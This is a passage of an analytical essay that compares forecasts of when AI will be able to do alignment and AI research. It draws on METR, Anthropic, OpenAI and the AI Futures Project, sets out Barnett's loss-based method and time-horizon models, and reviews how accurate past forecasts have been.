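This helps explain how Claude's share could rise more than 26-fold while Anthropic reported, in September, no sustained doubling in its pace of progress due to AI, which its safety policy treats as a threshold. METR's November estimate that progress had roughly doubled is compatible with that finding, because METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace had doubled, AI would account for a rise to about 1.8 times the old rate.

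METR's estimate also depends on how it does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under alternative choices, and 1.4 times when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that tests might have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other developers might tune their models more closely to benchmarks, to explain the lower figure. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

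Judgements about whether Anthropic had reached its threshold changed quickly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought from reading METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it.

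METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already passed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If experts with access to internal data can disagree by four months about when models passed a threshold, outsiders will struggle to tell whether models will become useful for alignment nine months before or after they gain some dangerous skill.

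### Measuring the order, and changing it

Nobody reports these measures on the same scale as usefulness for alignment. Anthropic's index covers all of its AI research and development, of which alignment may be a small part. If alignment makes up 6% of the work, an overall figure of 26% could mean that Claude leads 27% of capability research and 10% of alignment research, or that it leads 25% of capability research and 42% of alignment research.

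Most existing data come from capability benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether people can keep overseeing research as it accelerates. They propose measuring both regularly. A laboratory could start by publishing its automation ratings separately for alignment and capability research, along with how long each kind of project takes.

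Developers can also change the order deliberately. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new state-of-the-art model in research on later ones, except in safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, about one every month or two. At that pace, a 14-day wait would give safety researchers sole use of the newest model for a quarter to half of the time until the next one. A 60- to 90-day wait would usually leave capability researchers working with a model at least one generation behind.

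That head start is most useful if the alignment team has projects ready that a better model could advance within two weeks. It also applies to only one company. Amodei wrote that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A waiting period at Anthropic gives its safety researchers more time with each model, but it doesn't delay when a competitor's model becomes dangerous.

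## What dates do the measurements imply, and how have past forecasts done?

To get a date from a capability trend, a forecaster has to choose the threshold that the trend must reach. In their forecasting methods, Matthew Barnett sets a threshold for a model's loss, and the AI Futures Project sets one for the length of task that models can complete. Neither method is about alignment research, but both show how much of a date comes from the measurements and how much from the choice of threshold.

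### From loss to a date

Barnett (2023), in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, asked how low a model's loss must be before nobody can tell its scientific papers from a human expert's. Any defect in the papers would help a judge to tell them apart, so a model that passes has no such defects. The reverse isn't true, because a model could write excellent papers that look nothing like a person's. The method therefore estimates an upper limit on the compute needed. It has five steps:

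1. Subtract the floor *E* from the loss. The remainder, *d*, measures how far the model's predictions are from real text, per token.
2. Work out how much text an ideal judge would need. Each token moves the judge's log-odds by *d* on average, so being 90% sure takes about (ln 9)/*d*, or 2.2/*d*, tokens.
3. Multiply by a slowdown factor, because human judges need more text than an ideal one.
4. Choose the length of a scientific paper, find the *d* at which the model's text would pass for that long, and use a scaling law to find the compute that gives that *d*.
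5. Estimate when a developer will have that much compute.

Chinchilla's loss was about 0.25 above the floor by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, so an ideal judge would need about 9 tokens to tell its text from human writing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, which turns Barnett's method into a date, assumes a slowdown factor of about 53, meaning that a person would need about 53 times as many tokens as the ideal judge. That is about 470 tokens, or 350 words. An average paper is about 12 times as long, at about 5,600 tokens.

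Closing that gap takes far more than 12 times the compute. If a developer splits compute well between parameters and data, *d* falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.154), so text that passes for ten times as long needs about 3 million times the compute. An error in the slowdown factor changes the compute estimate just as steeply. Epoch AI took that factor from an internal poll and called it perhaps the most subjective input. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290.

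The table shows how this uncertainty affects the date. It starts from 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in mid-2023, a figure derived from Epoch AI's estimates of spending and prices. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

| Slowdown factor | Compute needed | Date if effective compute grows tenfold a year | Date if it grows tenfold every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 10²⁶ | 2024 | 2024 |
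| 53 | 6 × 10³⁰ | 2028 | 2034 |
| 10 | 3 × 10³⁵ | 2033 | 2043 |

The date in the first row is already wrong, and the dates in the other two span 15 years. Barnett's own central estimate was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations. One commenter put those figures into another forecasting model and got a range of 2029 to 2044. The range narrowed to 2027 to 2033 when he doubled the assumed returns to software research.

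With its latest inputs, Epoch AI gets a median of 2029 for transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The 10th percentile is 2025 and the 90th is 2084. An earlier version had a median of 2036. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, ran that version with inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median became 2052 with the experts' inputs and 2065 with inputs from superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The biggest cause of the difference was how fast they expected spending on training to grow, closely followed by how fast they expected algorithms to improve.

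Barnett thought his method would most likely be useless for forecasting, though he hoped it would improve on the alternatives. His scaling law describes web text, which may be easier to learn than scientific reasoning. A commenter also objected that important new papers differ from those already published, so a model could imitate the existing literature perfectly without adding to it. This objection is serious for alignment, which needs results that its papers don't yet contain. The method also predates reasoning models, whose abilities come partly from training that a pretraining scaling law doesn't cover.

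### From task length to a date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses METR's time horizons to forecast when AI could replace a company's whole coding staff, a milestone it calls an automated coder. The forecaster chooses the 80% time horizon that such a system would need, allowing for the fact that METR's tasks are tidier than a company's own projects. The model converts this horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it, then projects when a developer will have that much, accounting for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI speeding up its own development.

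Eli Lifland thinks an automated coder needs a horizon of 125 working years, while Daniel Kokotajlo thinks one working year is enough. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February 2026, which is 17.7 doublings short of Lifland's threshold and 10.7 short of Kokotajlo's. The table extends the trend from there, assuming the first doubling takes four months. It leaves out the forecasting model's adjustments for chips, staff and AI assistance.

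| Time each doubling takes | Reaches 1 year | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less than the last | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| The same as the last | September 2029 | December 2031 |
| 10% more than the last | January 2032 | October 2040 |

The disagreement about the required horizon hardly matters if doublings keep getting faster, but it matters a great deal if they get slower. The AI Futures Project expects them to get faster because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months. The measured horizons can't yet confirm that doublings are speeding up in this way. Kokotajlo himself leaned towards a different explanation for the faster growth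 since 2024, namely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning and couldn't keep expanding it at that pace.

The full model behaves the same way. Lifland's comparison for the AI Futures Project starts from Kokotajlo's median settings of April 2026, which gave a date of June 2028. Lengthening the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months moved the date to October 2028, and then raising the required horizon from 1 year to 125 years moved it to December 2029. The second change added only 14 months because of the assumption that later doublings come faster. When Kokotajlo dropped that assumption in December 2025, his date moved from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a doubling time of about four months.

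METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that this one assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Its author, Thomas Kwa, therefore built a model that has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. He assumes that AI could already do 25% to 50% of AI research and development in January 2026, and that this share rises along an S-shaped curve as the logarithm of effective compute increases. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

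Kwa's result depends heavily on how much extra capability it takes to automate more of the work. He thinks going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% would then take about 1,000 to 240 million times as much. If AI did half the work in January 2026 and effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, which is roughly his starting rate, models would reach 99% in September 2028 under the low estimate and July 2033 under the high one. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls his inputs educated guesses.

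By August 2026 the AI Futures Project also preferred another measure, how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest forecast based on it assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current speed-up at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the speed-up from an automated coder at 20. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of about May 2028.

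This method is less sensitive to the threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds under four months. But the current speed-up is uncertain. If it was 1.2 in August, as METR's second trial of programmers might suggest, the date moves to spring 2029. If it was 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, the date is September 2027.

The group also tried extrapolating the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing, but admit they may have been biased towards their existing views.

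### What the current dates refer to

The dates below are for very different achievements. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. OpenAI's date, from *Research acceleration*, is a company target.

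| Source | Date | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | mid-2028 | Automated coder |
| Lifland, April 2026 | mid-2030 | Automated coder |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030 | Automated coder |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher |
| METR, Kwa's model | 2032 | 99% of AI research and development automated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047 | Better than top professionals at non-physical work |
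| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |

The first two rows are the last medians that the AI Futures Project stated in words, and they are out of date. In November, its forecasters all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. In their model an automated coder comes first, so their medians for that must now be no later than the end of 2027. The forecasters also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

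The superforecasters' 2047 and Kokotajlo's 2028 are dates for different events. The superforecasters were predicting when AI would surpass top professionals in every office job, while Kokotajlo was predicting when a company would automate its coding, which could happen long before. But most of the gap is probably real disagreement, since Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project also expects AI to beat top experts at virtually all mental tasks within a few years.

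None of these dates is a forecast for alignment research, and nobody seems to have published one. OpenAI's automated AI researcher could be excellent at making models more capable but poor at judging whether they are safe. The closest thing is the timetable Leike gave in 2023, which was a plan, not a forecast.

### OpenAI's Superalignment timetable

Leike's team at OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027. Leike told Filan that by mid-2025 the team wanted a set of techniques it felt confident relying on to align an automated researcher, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, he said, it wanted to have mostly finished the researcher itself, if models were capable enough. OpenAI had promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise.

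The team did not last long enough to test the plan. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, ten months after announcing it, when Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. He continued the work at Anthropic.

The field had met part of the timetable by mid-2026. Wen and colleagues showed in April that agents could carry out experiments and invent training methods when a program could score the results. Automating the choice and interpretation of experiments, which Leike had seen as his own team's job, was behind schedule. In January 2026 he reported little progress on supervising hard, fuzzy tasks. In July the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study rejected both papers that agents had written on open-ended questions.

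Leike had also expected the problem to be less urgent if models weren't good enough to help by the deadline. This was only partly true in 2026, because GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk before anyone had shown that a model could do open-ended alignment research to an expert's standard.

### How other forecasts did

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores as of June 2022. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) reports that they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model got 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best model got 67.5%. They were too optimistic about one test, which measured how well image models resist deliberately altered pictures.

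The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but according to Hadshar, Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

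Specialists have also underestimated progress. In early 2026 a METR researcher wrote, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that forecasts made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

Forecasts of how AI changes real work have more often predicted change too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own development. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined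 them. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

That is a good result for such a detailed forecast, though the group was grading its own work. It thought the section on early 2026, about coding automation, was very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The group also found that AI had sped up research less than the scenario said, partly because the group had overestimated the initial speed-up.

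The model behind *AI 2027* had larger problems. With median inputs, it predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than an automated coder, in January 2027. In December, the AI Futures Project's new model predicted December 2031. About two years of that five-year difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and it had a bug. The group said such corrections had changed its views more than new evidence had.

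According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder moved earlier, from early 2032 to mid-2030 in the April 2026 update, and then to 2027 at the latest by November. A change of more than four years in under a year suggests that the true uncertainty is at least that large. Some of the change was a response to evidence that models had improved faster than the group expected.

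These cases are too few to reliably correct new forecasts, but forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on tests with clear scoring and to expect those scores to translate into faster work sooner than they did. Usefulness for alignment research depends on both, so a forecaster can't assume that it will come sooner than expected just because benchmark scores have.

### OpenAI's research intern

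In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had met the first goal, by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The definition allows agents a lot of help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people had to intervene in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed. The definition covers longer tasks. If the curve fitted earlier to OpenAI's October figures holds for those too, agents would complete about 17% of three-day tasks without help. An intern who often needs help can still be valuable. However, no outsider has confirmed the milestone, and it concerns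 AI research in general.

The fitted 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks was 2.2 hours in October 2026 and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate it would reach about 23 hours, or three working days, in March 2028, but a researcher's projects usually take months. OpenAI could still meet its March 2028 target if its agents improve faster or if it can divide the projects into short tasks.

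### A forecast for one kind of alignment project

A forecast for a bounded project is easier to make and check than one for the whole field. Suppose a team has found a way to stop a model from deceiving users on one test, and wants to know whether the fix works more generally. Say a researcher would need two weeks, or 80 hours, to design new tests, run them and interpret the results, and that an agent succeeds if two outside experts would rely on its conclusions without redoing the work.

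OpenAI's 2.2 hours is a better starting point than METR's longer horizons because it comes from real research. Alignment work is fuzzier than most AI research, so the horizon for this project is probably shorter, though nobody has measured by how much. A factor of five is a reasonable guess, because horizons on METR's tasks are roughly five times as long as on OpenAI's research. The starting horizon is then about 26 minutes, and 80 hours is 7.5 doublings away. At five months per doubling, agents would succeed at the project half the time at the end of 2029.

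The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | New date |
|---|---|
| Horizon doubles every 89 days | August 2028 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | October 2030 |
| Alignment horizon is no shorter than for other research | December 2028 |
| Alignment horizon is 25 times shorter | November 2030 |
| Team needs 80% success, and that horizon also doubles every 5 months | March 2031 |
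| Team needs 80% success, and that horizon keeps growing as slowly as in 2026 | early 2040s |

If a 50% success rate is enough, the date falls between January 2028 and January 2032, even with the two most or two least favourable assumptions combined. Changing the required success rate widens this range far more than changing any other assumption. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew by only about 30% between March and October 2026, and extrapolating that growth gives a date in the early 2040s. That date shouldn't be taken literally, because two measurements are a poor basis for a 16-year forecast, but they are a reason to doubt that reliability will follow the headline trend.

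Whether a 50% success rate is enough depends on how long experts take to check the work and how many failures they miss. If they catch every failure and each check takes 16 hours of expert time, the team needs two attempts on average and uses 32 hours instead of 80. If they accept a fifth of the bad work, about 17% of the conclusions they accept will be wrong at a 50% success rate, and about 5% at an 80% success rate. A team deciding whether a model is safe to release might find both error rates too high.

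Models may already manage far longer projects when the work can be checked easily and reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 models would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. An alignment team that could turn its question into a test that a program can score might therefore get useful work from models years before 2029.

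A laboratory could start checking this forecast within a year. Under the central assumptions, agents should succeed by October 2027 at half of the alignment tasks that take a researcher about 2.3 hours. If they succeed at half of the eight-hour tasks by then, the project is about nine months closer than forecast.
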